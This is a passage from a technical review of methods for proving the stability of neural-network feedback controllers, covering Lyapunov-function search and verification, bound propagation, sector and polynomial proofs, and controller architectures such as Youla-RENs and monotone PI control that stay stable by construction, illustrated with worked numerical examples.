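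Nothing in this argument depends on how the engineer obtained $\pi$. It needs a continuous closed loop, which networks with the usual activation functions provide on a smooth plant, and an equilibrium at the target. Training does not ensure the equilibrium. The best policy that Bloor and colleagues trained on the four tanks left an offset in tank 1, so a Lyapunov function could at most have proved convergence to the wrong level. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found that two earlier methods had mishandled this point, which made their convergence guarantees unsound. Their own policy has the form

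$$u = c\,\tanh\!\big(N(x) - N(x^*) + \tanh^{-1}(u^*/c)\big),$$

where $N$ is the network, $u^*$ the input that holds the plant at $x^*$, and $c$ the actuator limit. At $x=x^*$ the network terms cancel and the output is exactly $u^*$, whatever the weights.

### A policy with one neuron

A small example shows what a proof looks like. Take the plant $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k$, whose deviation grows by 20% per step without control, and the one-neuron policy $u=-\tanh(x)$. Try $V=x^2$. For positive $x$ the next state is $1.2x-\tanh x$. This is always greater than $-x$, so $V$ falls exactly when it is also less than $x$, that is, when

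$$\tanh x > 0.2x .$$

The inequality holds for $0<x<4.9995$ and, by symmetry, for the corresponding negative states, so the region of attraction contains every state with $|x|$ below about 5.0. The estimate is exact here because the loop has another equilibrium at 4.9995, beyond which the state grows without limit. The boundary is near 5 because the actuator limit described earlier lets the policy push by at most 1 per step, and the growth of $0.2x$ reaches 1 at $x=5$.

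Now let two such loops disturb each other with strength $c$:

$$x_1^+ = 1.2x_1 - \tanh x_1 + c\,x_2, \qquad x_2^+ = 1.2x_2 - \tanh x_2 + c\,x_1 .$$

Near zero, $\tanh x\approx x$, so each time step approximately multiplies small deviations by a matrix with 0.2 on the diagonal and $c$ off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are $0.2+c$, for equal deviations in the same direction, and $0.2-c$, for equal deviations in opposite directions. A discrete-time linear system is stable when every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, which here means $|c|<0.8$.

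At $c=0.3$ the eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.1, so an error at least halves at every step, but only if it is small. On the line $x_1=x_2=s$, the update is $s^+ = 1.5s-\tanh s$, which has a new equilibrium where $\tanh s = s/2$, at $s\approx1.9$. If both variables start at 2, the state diverges, although either loop alone would recover from 4.9. With $V=x_1^2+x_2^2$, the largest usable sublevel set is a disc of radius 2.7 that touches the new equilibrium. The true region of attraction is larger in places, since a start at $(3, 0)$ lies outside the disc and still converges.

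### Searching for the function

For a linear closed loop, $V$ can be found by solving a set of linear equations. No such method exists for nonlinear loops in general, so researchers commonly represent $V$ by a second neural network and train it. Training adjusts $V$ using only sampled states, so they alternate training with a search for states where the conditions fail. This *learner-verifier loop*, or counterexample-guided synthesis, became popular for neural controllers after Chang, Roohi and Gao's *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019).

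Ledesma Martin and Pauli's version is typical. They linearise the plant, compute the best linear controller for it and train the policy to imitate that controller, because joint training from random weights often fails to converge. With the policy fixed, they then train $V$ by penalising

$$\max\big(0,\; V(g(x)) - V(x) + \delta\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a small safety margin. After that they train both networks together. Every ten passes through the data, a search starts from random states and climbs the gradient of $V(g(x))-V(x)$ towards the worst violation it can find, and the violating states join the training data. This search is cheap but cannot show that no violation remains. When training ends, a verifier checks the whole region, and any counterexample it produces goes back into the data for another round.

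An engineer with a finished policy can run the same loop to train $V$ alone. Training the policy and $V$ together lets the policy change when no suitable $V$ exists for it, but the proof then applies to the changed policy rather than the original.

Older versions of the loop penalised violations of all of Lyapunov's conditions at once. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, argue that the competing penalties make the weights in the loss very hard to tune, so they build positivity into $V$ instead. Their function adds the squared distance $\|\phi(x)-\phi(x^*)\|^2$, where $\phi$ is a network, to a term that should be zero only at the target. As printed, that term depends on the square of the summed deviations, which is also zero when one variable is too high and another is too low by the same amount. At such points, $V$ is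 positive only if the network's output differs from its output at the target. Using the sum of the squared deviations would fix this.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli use $V=\tfrac12\|G(x)-G(0)\|^2$, where the architecture of $G$ keeps distances between outputs within fixed positive multiples of distances between inputs. $V$ therefore lies between two positive multiples of $\|x\|^2$ for any weights, and only the decrease condition needs checking. On a pendulum, this network certified on average about twice the area that a plain quadratic $V$ did. On a path-following vehicle, however, the less flexible quadratic certified more than twice as much as the network once they extended the check beyond the training region.

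The choice of training states matters as much. In Li and colleagues' cart-and-pole task, the region of attraction they eventually found filled less than 1% of the training region, so random sampling would have produced almost nothing but states outside it. They turned to a theorem by Vladimir Zubov, which describes the exact region of attraction. It uses a function $W$ that is 0 at the equilibrium, stays below 1 inside the region and approaches 1 at its edge. One such function is

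$$W(x) = \tanh\!\Big(a\int_0^\infty \|x(t)\|^p\,dt\Big),$$

where $x(t)$ is the trajectory from $x$, and $a$ and $p$ are positive constants. A trajectory that settles quickly has a small integral, and one that never settles has an infinite integral and $W=1$. Li and colleagues train their $V$ to approximate $W$, draw half the samples from states where it is clearly below 1 and half from states where it is close to 1, and enlarge the training region whenever converging trajectories leave it. A counterexample-guided stage follows.

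Success on sampled trajectories does not prove that a controller is stable. In an ablation on the cart and pole, every run trained with the Zubov stage alone passed a test on random trajectories, but none passed the formal check. With the counterexample stage added, all runs passed both.

### Checking every state

A verifier has to prove that an inequality $F(x)>0$ holds throughout a region, where $F(x)$ could be, for example, $V(x)-V(g(x))$. Chang, Roohi and Gao used dReal, a *satisfiability solver* that searches for a state violating the inequality and proves the inequality if it rules out every box of states. dReal can handle sines, exponentials and $\tanh$, but it runs on ordinary processors and uses crude bounds, so it slows down sharply as the networks grow.

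Dai and colleagues (2021) used *mixed-integer programming* for discrete-time loops. It suits the ReLU activation, $\max(0,z)$, which is linear on either side of zero. One binary variable per neuron records which side applies, and an optimiser then finds the largest value of $V(g(x))-V(x)$ in each cell of the region. If all the maxima are negative, the decrease condition holds. The encoding of the network is exact, but the number of on-off combinations can double with each neuron whose input can be either positive or negative. The method also replaces a nonlinear plant's equations with linear bounds, so the test can fail even when the decrease condition holds.

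Yang and colleagues (2024) moved to *bound propagation*, which is now the main way to handle larger problems. It computes a guaranteed lower bound on $F$ over a whole box of states at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on the leading program of this kind.

1. Write $F$ as a chain of elementary operations, including the plant, the policy and $V$. For each nonlinear operation, compute the range its input can take when $x$ lies in the box.
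2. Enclose each operation between two straight lines that are valid on that range. If a ReLU's input $z$ ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$, the upper line is $u(z-l)/(u-l)$ and the lower line is $\alpha z$, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the range does not include zero, the ReLU is already a straight line and the enclosure is exact.
3. Work backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's values. For a lower bound on $F$, substitute the lower line wherever the weight is positive and the upper line wherever it is negative. This leaves a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. Repeat until only the state remains, giving $F(x)\ge a\cdot x+b$.
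4. Minimise $a\cdot x+b$ over the box, which only requires picking the right corner. If the minimum is positive, the inequality holds for every state in the box.

The one-neuron policy shows why the lines help. For positive $x$, the task is to prove $\tanh x-0.2x>0$, say for $1\le x\le4.9$. Plain interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, so it subtracts the largest $0.2x$, 0.98, from the smallest $\tanh x$, 0.76. The resulting lower bound of −0.22 is too low to prove the inequality. On this interval $\tanh$ curves downwards, so it lies above the straight line joining its endpoints, which gives $\tanh x\ge0.70+0.061x$. Subtracting $0.2x$ leaves $0.70-0.139x$, whose minimum on the interval is 0.02, which proves the inequality there.

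When the bound is inconclusive, the program cuts the box in two and tries again, a method called *branch and bound*. The gap between the lines can be narrower on a smaller box. In the example, one cut at 2.95 is enough even for interval arithmetic, whose bounds on the two halves are 0.17 and 0.01. Under the tutorial's preferred rule, the program cuts the edge $i$ with the largest $|a_i|(u_i-l_i)$, where the linear bound varies most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, and each bound takes about as much computation as one gradient.

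Sublevel sets are usually not boxes, so the tutorial rewrites the discrete-time condition to apply to the whole box $B$. The new condition requires that at every state in $B$, either $V(x)\ge\rho$, or the next state lies in $B$ and $V$ falls by at least a fixed fraction. States outside the sublevel set satisfy this automatically, so the program only has to check the next state and the decrease in $V$ for states inside it.

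The program's bounds are differentiable in the networks' weights, so training can increase them directly. With this *certified training*, a controller for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

Near the equilibrium, numerical bounds cannot confirm that the margin is positive, because $V$ stops changing at the equilibrium and the margin shrinks to zero. Most methods therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, so they no longer prove asymptotic stability, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge. Lu and colleagues warn that a controller can pass such a check and still fail to stabilise the target. Li and colleagues (2025) leave out a small sublevel set and prove that every trajectory enters it and stays there, which makes the omission safer.

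A separate argument can sometimes prove convergence from the omitted set near zero. For the one-neuron policy, $x-\tanh x\le x^3/3$ when $x\ge0$, so the next state is at most $0.2x+x^3/3$, which is less than $x$ for all positive $x$ up to 1.5. Together with the result for the box from 1 to 4.9, this proves convergence to exactly zero from every $|x|\le4.9$. For a larger network, the same approach requires an explicit bound on how far the closed loop departs from its linearisation across the omitted set.

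### Replacing each neuron by a sector

Another approach avoids searching the state space. It replaces each activation by a wedge-shaped region, or *sector*, that contains its graph, and proves stability for everything the sector allows. On $|x|\le R$, the graph of $y=\tanh x$ lies between the lines $y=mx$ and $y=x$, with $m=\tanh(R)/R$. A single inequality expresses this:

$$(y-mx)(x-y)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

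To prove that $V=Px^2$ falls for the one-neuron loop, look for $P>0$ and $\lambda\ge0$ such that

$$P(1.2x-y)^2 - Px^2 + \lambda\,(y-mx)(x-y)\ <\ 0 \quad\text{for all } (x,y)\neq(0,0).$$

The last term on the left is never negative for the real network, so the change in $V$, given by the first two terms, must be negative. The left side is a quadratic form in $x$ and $y$ whose coefficients depend linearly on $P$ and $\lambda$. The condition is therefore a *linear matrix inequality*, which standard semidefinite-programming software can solve. With $m=0.25$, which covers $|x|\le3.99$, the choice $P=1$ and $\lambda=2$ turns the left side into

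$$-0.06x^2+0.1xy-y^2,$$

which is negative for every nonzero pair. Lowering $m$ towards 0.2 extends the proof to just short of 5.0, so here the method loses nothing.

With several neurons, the sector proof is usually conservative, because the inequality must hold for every combination of slopes in the sectors, including combinations that the network never produces. For the two coupled loops at $c=0.3$ and $V=x_1^2+x_2^2$, it covers a disc of radius 1.9, which has half the area of the disc of radius 2.7 on which $V$ actually falls.

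Polynomial descriptions can be tighter. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, describe a ReLU $y=\max(0,z)$ exactly by

$$y\ge0,\qquad y-z\ge0,\qquad y\,(y-z)=0 .$$

For a plant with polynomial dynamics, one method is to search for a Lyapunov function $V$ whose required inequalities follow from writing suitable polynomials as sums of squares. This search is a semidefinite program. Unlike a pure verifier, it finds $V$ and proves that $V$ meets the inequalities in one calculation. It can be applied to any fixed network of a supported type, so it suits policies that are already trained.

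No finite set of polynomial inequalities describes $\tanh$ exactly. A simple approximation requires $-1\le y\le1$ and $y(x-y)\ge0$. This is too loose for the one-neuron example because it allows $y=0$ at every state, which means no control, and the uncontrolled plant is unstable. The proof needs the positive lower slope $m$. Detailleur and colleagues instead propose new activation functions that behave much like $\tanh$ but have an exact polynomial description. An engineer has to choose these before training.

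No procedure is likely to be both exact and fast for every case. Detailleur and colleagues note from earlier work that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general, even when the network has a single neuron. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. When the network has only one neuron, the difficulty must come from the plant, mainly from its number of states.

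### How many states a proof can cover

The number of states limits all the methods that divide the state space. Halving every edge of a box produces 16 smaller boxes if the plant has four states, 256 if it has eight and 4,096 if it has twelve. The table shows the largest plant for which each of three recent studies verified a decrease condition throughout its certified region, apart from a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. One of the three is *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026).

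| Study | Largest plant | States | Time to verify the decrease | What the proof shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Cart and pole | 4 | 21 hours | Every trajectory enters a small set and stays |
| Wei and colleagues (2026) | Robot arm | 8 | 5 to 9.5 hours | The same, under bounded disturbances |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) | Pendulum; path-following vehicle | 2 | Minutes | $V$ falls outside a small neighbourhood |

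Li and colleagues report regions of attraction 5 to 150,000 times larger than earlier methods found, and verification 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. The factor of 150,000, however, is for a six-state quadrotor, where a gradient search found no counterexample but the verifier did not complete a proof. In the cases they did prove, the regions were about 2 to 6 times larger by volume than the best earlier ones on two-state plants, and 330 times larger on the cart and pole. The size comparison is also between different kinds of model, since the earlier methods used discrete time and Li and colleagues used continuous time. The speed comparison covers only two-state plants, on which the longest dReal run took 11 hours and bound propagation took 4 seconds. On the cart and pole, dReal returned no result.

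For the six-state quadrotor, the proof shows only that trajectories starting where $V\le0.2$ remain there, not that they converge. It required checking a thin shell of states across which $V$ varies by 0.00001, which took 58 hours. With twelve states, more than a million sampled trajectories all converged, but longer searches often found states that violated the Lyapunov condition. Continuous time makes the check harder because the condition multiplies the gradient of $V$ by the rate of change of the plant's state, and linear bounds on products are loose.

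Wei and colleagues reach eight states by restricting the networks. A cap on how fast each network's output can change, its *Lipschitz constant*, also gives explicit caps on the second and third derivatives of $V$. Let $\Phi$ be the quantity that must stay positive, $x_m$ the centre of a box and $v$ the vector of its half-widths. Knowing only that $\Phi$ changes at a rate of at most $K$ gives the bound $\Phi(x_m)-K\|v\|$. Using the gradient at the centre and a cap $H$ on the second derivative gives

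$$\Phi(x)\ \ge\ \Phi(x_m)-|\nabla\Phi(x_m)|\cdot v-\tfrac12H\|v\|^2 ,$$

where the bars mean the absolute value of each entry. The uncertain part now shrinks with the square of the box's size. In the worst case, the number of boxes needed for accuracy $\delta$ grows like $\delta^{-n/2}$ with $n$ states, instead of $\delta^{-n}$. For eight states, ten times more accuracy can therefore cost 10,000 times as many boxes rather than 100 million. The growth is still exponential in $n$. The decrease condition itself is not smooth enough for this formula, because the actuators saturate, so Wei and colleagues derive a special version for it.

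On the cart and pole, their verifier needed 13 seconds to check the decrease condition with the smallest network, while dReal had not finished after four hours. The 21 hours in the table for the same kind of plant are not directly comparable, because the region, the networks and the excluded neighbourhood all differ. Alpha-beta-CROWN had numerical errors on most of the decrease conditions in Wei and colleagues' tests, so those tests provide little evidence of its speed on such conditions.

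The result for the arm has other limits. The proof leaves out a ball of radius 0.24 around the target, although the bounds on the first four states, the joint positions, are only 0.50 to 0.59 on either side. The disturbance is a force of at most 0.025 newtons, the weight of about 2.5 grams. The algorithm can also accept a condition that holds only to within $10^{-6}$, and near the edge of the ball this tolerance is larger than the rate of decrease the proof requires. The proof is strict only if the run ends with a lower bound of at least zero.

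The four-tank system has few enough states for these methods, with only six even if the policy accumulates the error in both lower tanks, but none of these studies tried it. One obstacle would be the outflow $\sqrt{2gh}$, whose slope becomes infinite as a tank empties, so methods that rely on bounded derivatives would have to exclude nearly empty tanks. Much larger plants probably need certificates built from smaller ones for the separate loops, or networks that are stable by design. All the proofs apply to the model, and they cover the real plant only as far as the model's error stays within a known bound.

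### When the search fails

A verifier may prove the inequality, find a state that violates it, or run out of time. A timeout doesn't show whether the controller is stable, because the bounds may have been too loose or the region may have needed more boxes than the verifier could check in time.

A violating state is more informative, but it refutes the candidate $V$ and leaves the closed loop's stability open. The plant that de Brusse and colleagues used to study discounting is an example. Without control it obeys

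$$x_1^+=-0.97x_1,\qquad x_2^+=3.88x_1+0.97x_2 ,$$

and it is stable, since its eigenvalues are −0.97 and 0.97. Yet from $(1,0)$ it moves to $(-0.97,\,3.88)$, and $V=x_1^2+x_2^2$ jumps from 1 to 16. The function $V=5000x_1^2+x_2^2$ falls at every step and proves stability. A search limited to equal weights would have failed on a plant that has nothing wrong with it.

Converse theorems guarantee that every suitably regular, asymptotically stable system has a Lyapunov function, but they generally give no practical way to construct one. A search can therefore fail on a stable system because the chosen family of functions contains no valid Lyapunov function, training did not find one, or the verifier could not confirm the one that training found.

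An equilibrium is provably unstable, and has no Lyapunov function, if the linearisation has an eigenvalue of magnitude greater than 1, as the coupled loops do at $c=0.9$. A second equilibrium, such as the one near $(1.9,1.9)$ at $c=0.3$, limits the region of attraction without making the target unstable. Engineers can check for both before starting a computationally intensive search. If they find neither and the search still fails, they can try a smaller region, a richer family for $V$, or a policy that changes less sharply.

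## Can a network be built so that training cannot make it unstable?

Verifying the stability of a trained network can take hours and still be inconclusive. If a network is built so that every setting of its weights stabilises the plant, engineers can train it on any reward without a separate stability test, and the policy is stable even if training stops early. The drawbacks depend on how much engineers must know about the plant in advance and which good policies the restricted design excludes.

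### Reacting only to surprises

The oldest construction is easiest to follow on a plant that is stable without control, such as the four tanks. Write $P$ for the map from past inputs to outputs and $v$ for the combined effect of disturbances on the outputs, so that $y = Pu + v$. The controller runs a model of the plant alongside the real one, gives it the same inputs, and subtracts the prediction from the measurement:

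$$\tilde y = y - Pu = v, \qquad u = Q(\tilde y).$$

Here $Q$ is the learned part, usually a network with memory. If the model is exact, the effect of $u$ cancels, and the *surprise* $\tilde y$ contains only the disturbance. The disturbance affects the input, which affects the output, but nothing returns to $Q$. With no feedback to cause instability, the closed loop is stable whenever $Q$ is.

Every stabilising controller can be written in this form. If a controller stabilises the plant, the response of $u$ to $v$ in its closed loop is stable, and using that response as $Q$ in the scheme above reproduces the controller. The stable choices of $Q$ therefore give exactly the stabilising controllers. Dante Youla and colleagues published this result for linear plants in 1976, and it is now called the *Youla parametrisation*. In *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024), Galimberti,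 Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate prove a version for stable nonlinear plants whose outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the inputs.

A stable $Q$ can still leave a steady offset in the outputs. If the plant and $Q$ are both linear, a constant disturbance $v$ eventually shifts the outputs by $v + GQ_0v$, where $G$ and $Q_0$ are the steady-state gain matrices of the plant and $Q$. Removing the offset requires $Q_0 = -G^{-1}$. Training will only approximate this value unless the designer builds it into $Q$.

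For an unstable plant, a model running on its own would drift away from the real state. The scheme then needs a *base controller* that already stabilises the plant and an *observer*, a model that measurements continually correct. For the linear plant $x^+ = Ax + Bu + w$ with measurements $y = Cx + v$, where $v$ is now sensor noise, the controller is

$$\hat x^+ = A\hat x + Bu + L(y - C\hat x), \qquad u = -K\hat x + Q(y - C\hat x).$$

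Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's gives the estimation error $\tilde x = x-\hat x$:

$$\tilde x^+ = (A-LC)\,\tilde x + w - Lv .$$

The input has cancelled again, so the learned part cannot influence the surprises it receives.

With an exactly measured state and the base controller $-0.9x$, the plant $x^+ = 1.2x + u + w$ becomes $x^+ = 0.3x + w$. The surprise, $x_t - 1.2x_{t-1} - u_{t-1}$, equals the last disturbance, $w_{t-1}$. If training produces a $Q$ that multiplies the surprise by −1.5, the loop becomes $x_{t+1} = 0.3x_t - 1.5w_{t-1} + w_t$, which settles once the disturbances stop. In *residual* reinforcement learning, a common alternative, the learned part acts on the measurement itself, so the same multiplier gives $x^+ = -1.2x + w$, which diverges.

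### Keeping the learned part stable

The scheme still requires a $Q$ that is stable for every setting of its weights. For a single internal state $q$, one can write $\dot q = -\big(\varepsilon + \log(1+e^{\theta})\big)\,q$ plus an input term, with a small fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The state decays at a rate of at least $\varepsilon$ whatever value training gives $\theta$. Because $\theta$ needs no constraint, standard gradient descent works unchanged.

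Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, use a much richer network of this kind, the *recurrent equilibrium network* (REN). It combines a linear memory with a layer of neurons that may depend on one another, so computing its output can mean solving an equation at every time step. A formula converts any list of real numbers into weights for which the network is *contracting*. This means that two copies with different starting states but the same inputs approach each other exponentially:

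$$|q^a_t - q^b_t| \le C\,r^{\,t}\,|q^a_0 - q^b_0|, \qquad r<1 .$$

The formula also makes the network *Lipschitz* by capping its Lipschitz constant. RENs can approximate any contracting and Lipschitz system. Barbara and colleagues call a REN combined with the observer and base controller a *Youla-REN*. For linear plants, they prove that contracting and Lipschitz choices of $Q$ produce every contracting and Lipschitz closed loop and no others. However, solving the equation is slow for large networks, and sparse structures such as convolutions are hard to include.

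### What changes for a nonlinear plant

In a nonlinear plant, the input may fail to cancel. Barbara and colleagues give an example with one state, shown here with its reference signal at zero:

$$x^+ = 0.5|x| + u + w, \qquad \hat x^+ = 0.5|\hat x| + u .$$

The difference $\tilde x = x - \hat x$ obeys $\tilde x^+ = 0.5|x| - 0.5|\hat x| + w$. The input affects which side of the kink at zero $x$ and $\hat x$ fall on, and this changes the next difference, so the input again feeds back into the signal that determines it. With the stable rule $u = \min(2.5 - 5\tilde x,\,0)$ and a constant disturbance $w=2$, the state settles near −1.4 when the equations are iterated from $x=0$, $\hat x=-1$. From $x=-1$, $\hat x=0$, it ends up cycling indefinitely through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3.

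The state remains bounded in both cases, and this holds in general if the observer and the base-controlled loop are contracting and Lipschitz. The surprises then have a bound that depends on the disturbance and the initial estimation error, but not on $u$. Barbara and colleagues prove that trajectories end up within a tube whose width is proportional to the disturbance, and that they converge when the disturbance is zero. This weaker guarantee matters for regulation because constant disturbances, such as a steady leak from a tank, are common, and it allows the levels to cycle for as long as the leak lasts.

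The stronger result holds again when the full state is measured and the controller predicts each state from the last measured state instead of the last estimate. The surprise then exactly equals the previous disturbance, even in a nonlinear plant. In the example above, $x$ is already measured exactly, so predicting from the measured state would be enough to remove the cycle.

A global guarantee also requires a base controller that works from every state. Such a controller may not exist if the plant is unstable and its actuators are limited. Even if one exists, it is hard to design for a nonlinear robot, whereas engineers can routinely compute a linear controller that works near the target.

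Furieri (2026), in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback*, starts from such a local controller. The plant is $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$ with a fully measured state, and the aim is *local exponential stability*, meaning that every trajectory starting close enough to the target converges at least as fast as a decaying exponential. The controller is

$$\dot{\hat x} = f(x) + g(x)u - s(x-\hat x), \qquad u = K\hat x + h(q,\hat x, x),$$

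where $K$ stabilises the linearised plant and $q$ is the memory of the learned part. Since $f$ and $g$ use the measured state in both equations, they cancel from the error $e = x - \hat x$, leaving $\dot e = s(e)$. The designer chooses $s$ so that $e$ decays. The memory $q$ must also decay when $e=0$, and $h$ must be zero when $q$ and $e$ both are.

The proof follows the influence from $e$ to $q$ and from both to $x$. Each part has its own Lyapunov function, and Furieri adds them as $V = V_x + aV_e + bV_q$. Near the target, with positive constants $c$, $M$ and $M'$,

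$$\dot V \le -\tfrac{c}{2}\|x\|^2 - \big(\tfrac{bc}{2} - M\big)\|q\|^2 - \big(ac - bM' - M\big)\|e\|^2 .$$

A large enough $b$ makes the second bracket positive, and then a large enough $a$ makes the third positive. Furieri also proves the converse: every continuously differentiable state-feedback controller that makes the target locally exponentially stable has this form, because $q$ can contain a simulated copy of the plant together with that controller.

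The theorem guarantees that a region of attraction exists but doesn't give its size. Training could shrink the region to a hundredth of a degree around upright without violating the theorem, so an engineer still needs the verification methods described earlier to find out where the policy works. Furieri compared the new form with two residual networks of the same size, about 7,300 parameters, on a simulated cart and pendulum that had to avoid two obstacles. The new form reached a lower training loss in fewer episodes. The residual network with memory eventually came close, but the one without memory became unstable in one of five training runs, and its cost rose sharply in two others.

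### Results in training, and with a wrong model

Barbara and colleagues compared similar architectures on several simulated plants. In one task, the reward penalized only control effort, so the optimal policy was to do nothing, which would have let the plant go unstable. The Youla-REN reduced the cost well below that of the base controller while keeping the loop stable. Another task used a classic linear plant whose optimal controller tolerates almost no error. Residual networks trained on 100-second runs appeared stable over that time, but some diverged in longer tests. The Youla-RENs remained stable and came close to the optimal cost, so restricting the network barely worsened performance on this plant. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) applies the same structure to fast flight.

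Both the cancellation and the guarantee depend on the model. If the real plant is $\tilde P$ and the model is $P$, the surprise becomes

$$\tilde y = v + (\tilde P - P)\,u ,$$

so part of the input's effect returns to $Q$. Let $\kappa_Q$ and $\kappa_\Delta$ be the largest factors by which $Q$ and the model error can amplify a signal. Leaving out the effect of the starting state, $\|u\| \le \kappa_Q(\|v\| + \kappa_\Delta\|u\|)$, and therefore

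$$\|u\| \le \frac{\kappa_Q}{1-\kappa_Q\kappa_\Delta}\,\|v\| \qquad\text{if } \kappa_Q\kappa_\Delta < 1 .$$

Galimberti and colleagues prove this condition for stable plants, and the same calculation applies to a plant with its base controller in place. Suppose the deviation in the one-variable example really grows by 25% per step instead of the 20% in the model. The base controller then leaves $0.35x$, the surprise contains an extra $0.05x_{t-1}$, and the learned part must have a gain below 13. At exactly 13, a linear $Q$ of the wrong sign puts the loop at the edge of instability. Without a cap, training could push the gain past 13.

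The size of the model error is often unknown. In that case, Galimberti and colleagues suggest reducing the gain of $Q$ until the loop is stable, which is a sensible way to tune it but doesn't guarantee stability in advance. When engineers know the error's range, the cap on the gain can be mild. Barbara and colleagues trained a controller for a linearised cart and pole whose pole weighed anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg, limiting the gain of $Q$ separately for slow and fast signals. The policy was stable over the whole range and performed almost as well as a steady optimal controller designed for each exact mass. A residual network with memory was unstable for light poles. Capping a residual network's gain also made it provably stable, but it performed far worse because the cap had to be much tighter. The input affects the raw measurement much more strongly than it affects the surprise.

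These guarantees apply to networks with fixed weights. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) adds conditions on the gain that keep the closed loop stable even if the controller updates its network while the plant runs.

### Monotone PI control for passive plants

Some plants have a structural property that can replace an exact model. Cui and colleagues use *equilibrium-independent passivity*. A plant has the strict form of this property if each steady input $u^*$ in some set has exactly one steady state $x^*$, and there is a *storage function* $S(x,x^*)$, zero at $x^*$ and positive elsewhere, with

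$$\dot S \le -\rho\,\|y-y^*\|^2 + (y-y^*)^\top(u-u^*), \qquad \rho>0 .$$

We can think of $S$ as stored energy, the last term as the rate at which the input supplies energy, and the term with $\rho$ as a loss. Ordinary passivity requires such an inequality around one chosen equilibrium. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Structured Neural-PI Control for Networked Systems* that the equilibrium of a large network can be hard to compute in advance, so a property that holds around every equilibrium is useful.

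A single draining tank qualifies. With inflow $u$, outflow $q(h)$ and $S = \tfrac12A(h-h^*)^2$,

$$\dot S = (h-h^*)(u-u^*) - (h-h^*)\big(q(h)-q(h^*)\big).$$

The outflow rises with the level, so the last product is positive and, for levels up to a fixed height, at least $\rho(h-h^*)^2$.

The controller generalises the PI rule. With set point $\bar y$,

$$u = p(\bar y - y) + r(s), \qquad \dot s = \bar y - y ,$$

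where $p$ and $r$ are learned functions instead of gain matrices. Both must be *strictly monotone*, which for several variables means

$$\big(p(a)-p(b)\big)^\top(a-b) > 0 \quad\text{whenever } a\ne b .$$

For one variable, this is an increasing function. When there are several, the rule allows one output to fall as another variable's error rises, so pumps can still compensate for each other.

Cui and colleagues build monotone functions by taking the gradients of strictly convex functions. A strictly convex $\Phi$ lies above its tangents, so $\Phi(a) > \Phi(b) + \nabla\Phi(b)^\top(a-b)$, and the same holds with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. Adding the two inequalities gives the monotonicity condition for $\nabla\Phi$. They make the network for $\Phi$ convex by using positive weights between layers and the activation $\tfrac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, a smooth version of the ReLU. The weights on the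 original input can have either sign.

To prove stability, they add a second term to the storage function, the gap between $\Phi_I$ and its tangent at $s^*$, where $r=\nabla\Phi_I$:

$$V = S(x,x^*) + \Phi_I(s) - \Phi_I(s^*) - r(s^*)^\top(s-s^*) .$$

At equilibrium $y^*=\bar y$, so $\dot s = -(y-y^*)$, and the added term changes at the rate $-(r(s)-r(s^*))^\top(y-y^*)$. In the plant's inequality, the input deviation is

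$$u-u^* = \big[p(\bar y-y)-p(0)\big] + \big[r(s)-r(s^*)\big].$$

Its second bracket contributes $+(r(s)-r(s^*))^\top(y-y^*)$ to $\dot S$, which cancels the rate of the added term exactly. The monotonicity of $p$ makes the remaining product zero or negative, leaving

$$\dot V \le -\rho\,\|y-y^*\|^2 .$$

No property of the plant beyond passivity enters, so the result survives changes in masses, loads or hole sizes that leave the plant passive.

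The published proof has a gap at the last step. Cui and colleagues conclude that $\dot V$ is zero only at the equilibrium, but the bound is zero whenever $y=y^*$, even if $s$ has not settled. An invariance argument can close the gap by showing that the system cannot remain at $y=y^*$ unless it is at the equilibrium. In the single tank, holding $h$ at $h^*$ requires an inflow of $u^*$, which forces $r(s)=r(s^*)$ and therefore $s=s^*$. This property must be proved separately for other plants.

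Training can also break two of the theorem's conditions. If the weights on the input become zero or fail to span every direction, $\Phi$ is flat in some direction and therefore not strictly convex. With this activation, the gradient of $\Phi_I$ is also bounded, so $r(s)$ may be unable to supply the steady input that a heavy load requires. In that case, no equilibrium exists and $s$ grows without bound, much like windup. Adding a small fixed multiple of $\|z\|^2$ to each convex function of $z$ would fix both problems, as long as the actuators can deliver the input.

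Cui and colleagues tested the design in simulation on a platoon of 20 vehicles and on a standard 39-bus model of the New England power grid. They report transient costs, which count error and effort before the system settles, at least 30% below those of the best linear controllers, PI rules with trained gains. Networks of the same kind without the weight restrictions were unstable. In the platoon, such a network was trained on 6-second runs and looked stable for about 10 seconds before the speeds diverged. On the grid, the restricted controller brought the generators back to 60 hertz after sudden load changes, even when each could use only its own measurement. These experiments don't measure how much the restriction worsens performance, because no unrestricted network was stable enough for comparison.

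The restriction excludes some controllers. A gradient's matrix of slopes is symmetric, so error 1 must affect input 2 as strongly as error 2 affects input 1. Many stabilising PI matrices lack this symmetry.

A more serious limit is that many plants, including the four tanks, are not passive. Plants with right-half-plane zeros are not passive, which rules out the harder valve setting. The easier setting, with splits of 0.70 and 0.60, fails too. In the linearised model, if both pump flows rise and fall together about once a minute, the water passing through the upper tanks arrives so late that the supply term averages below zero. Weighting the two loops differently does not fix this. A monotone controller might still stabilise the tanks, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

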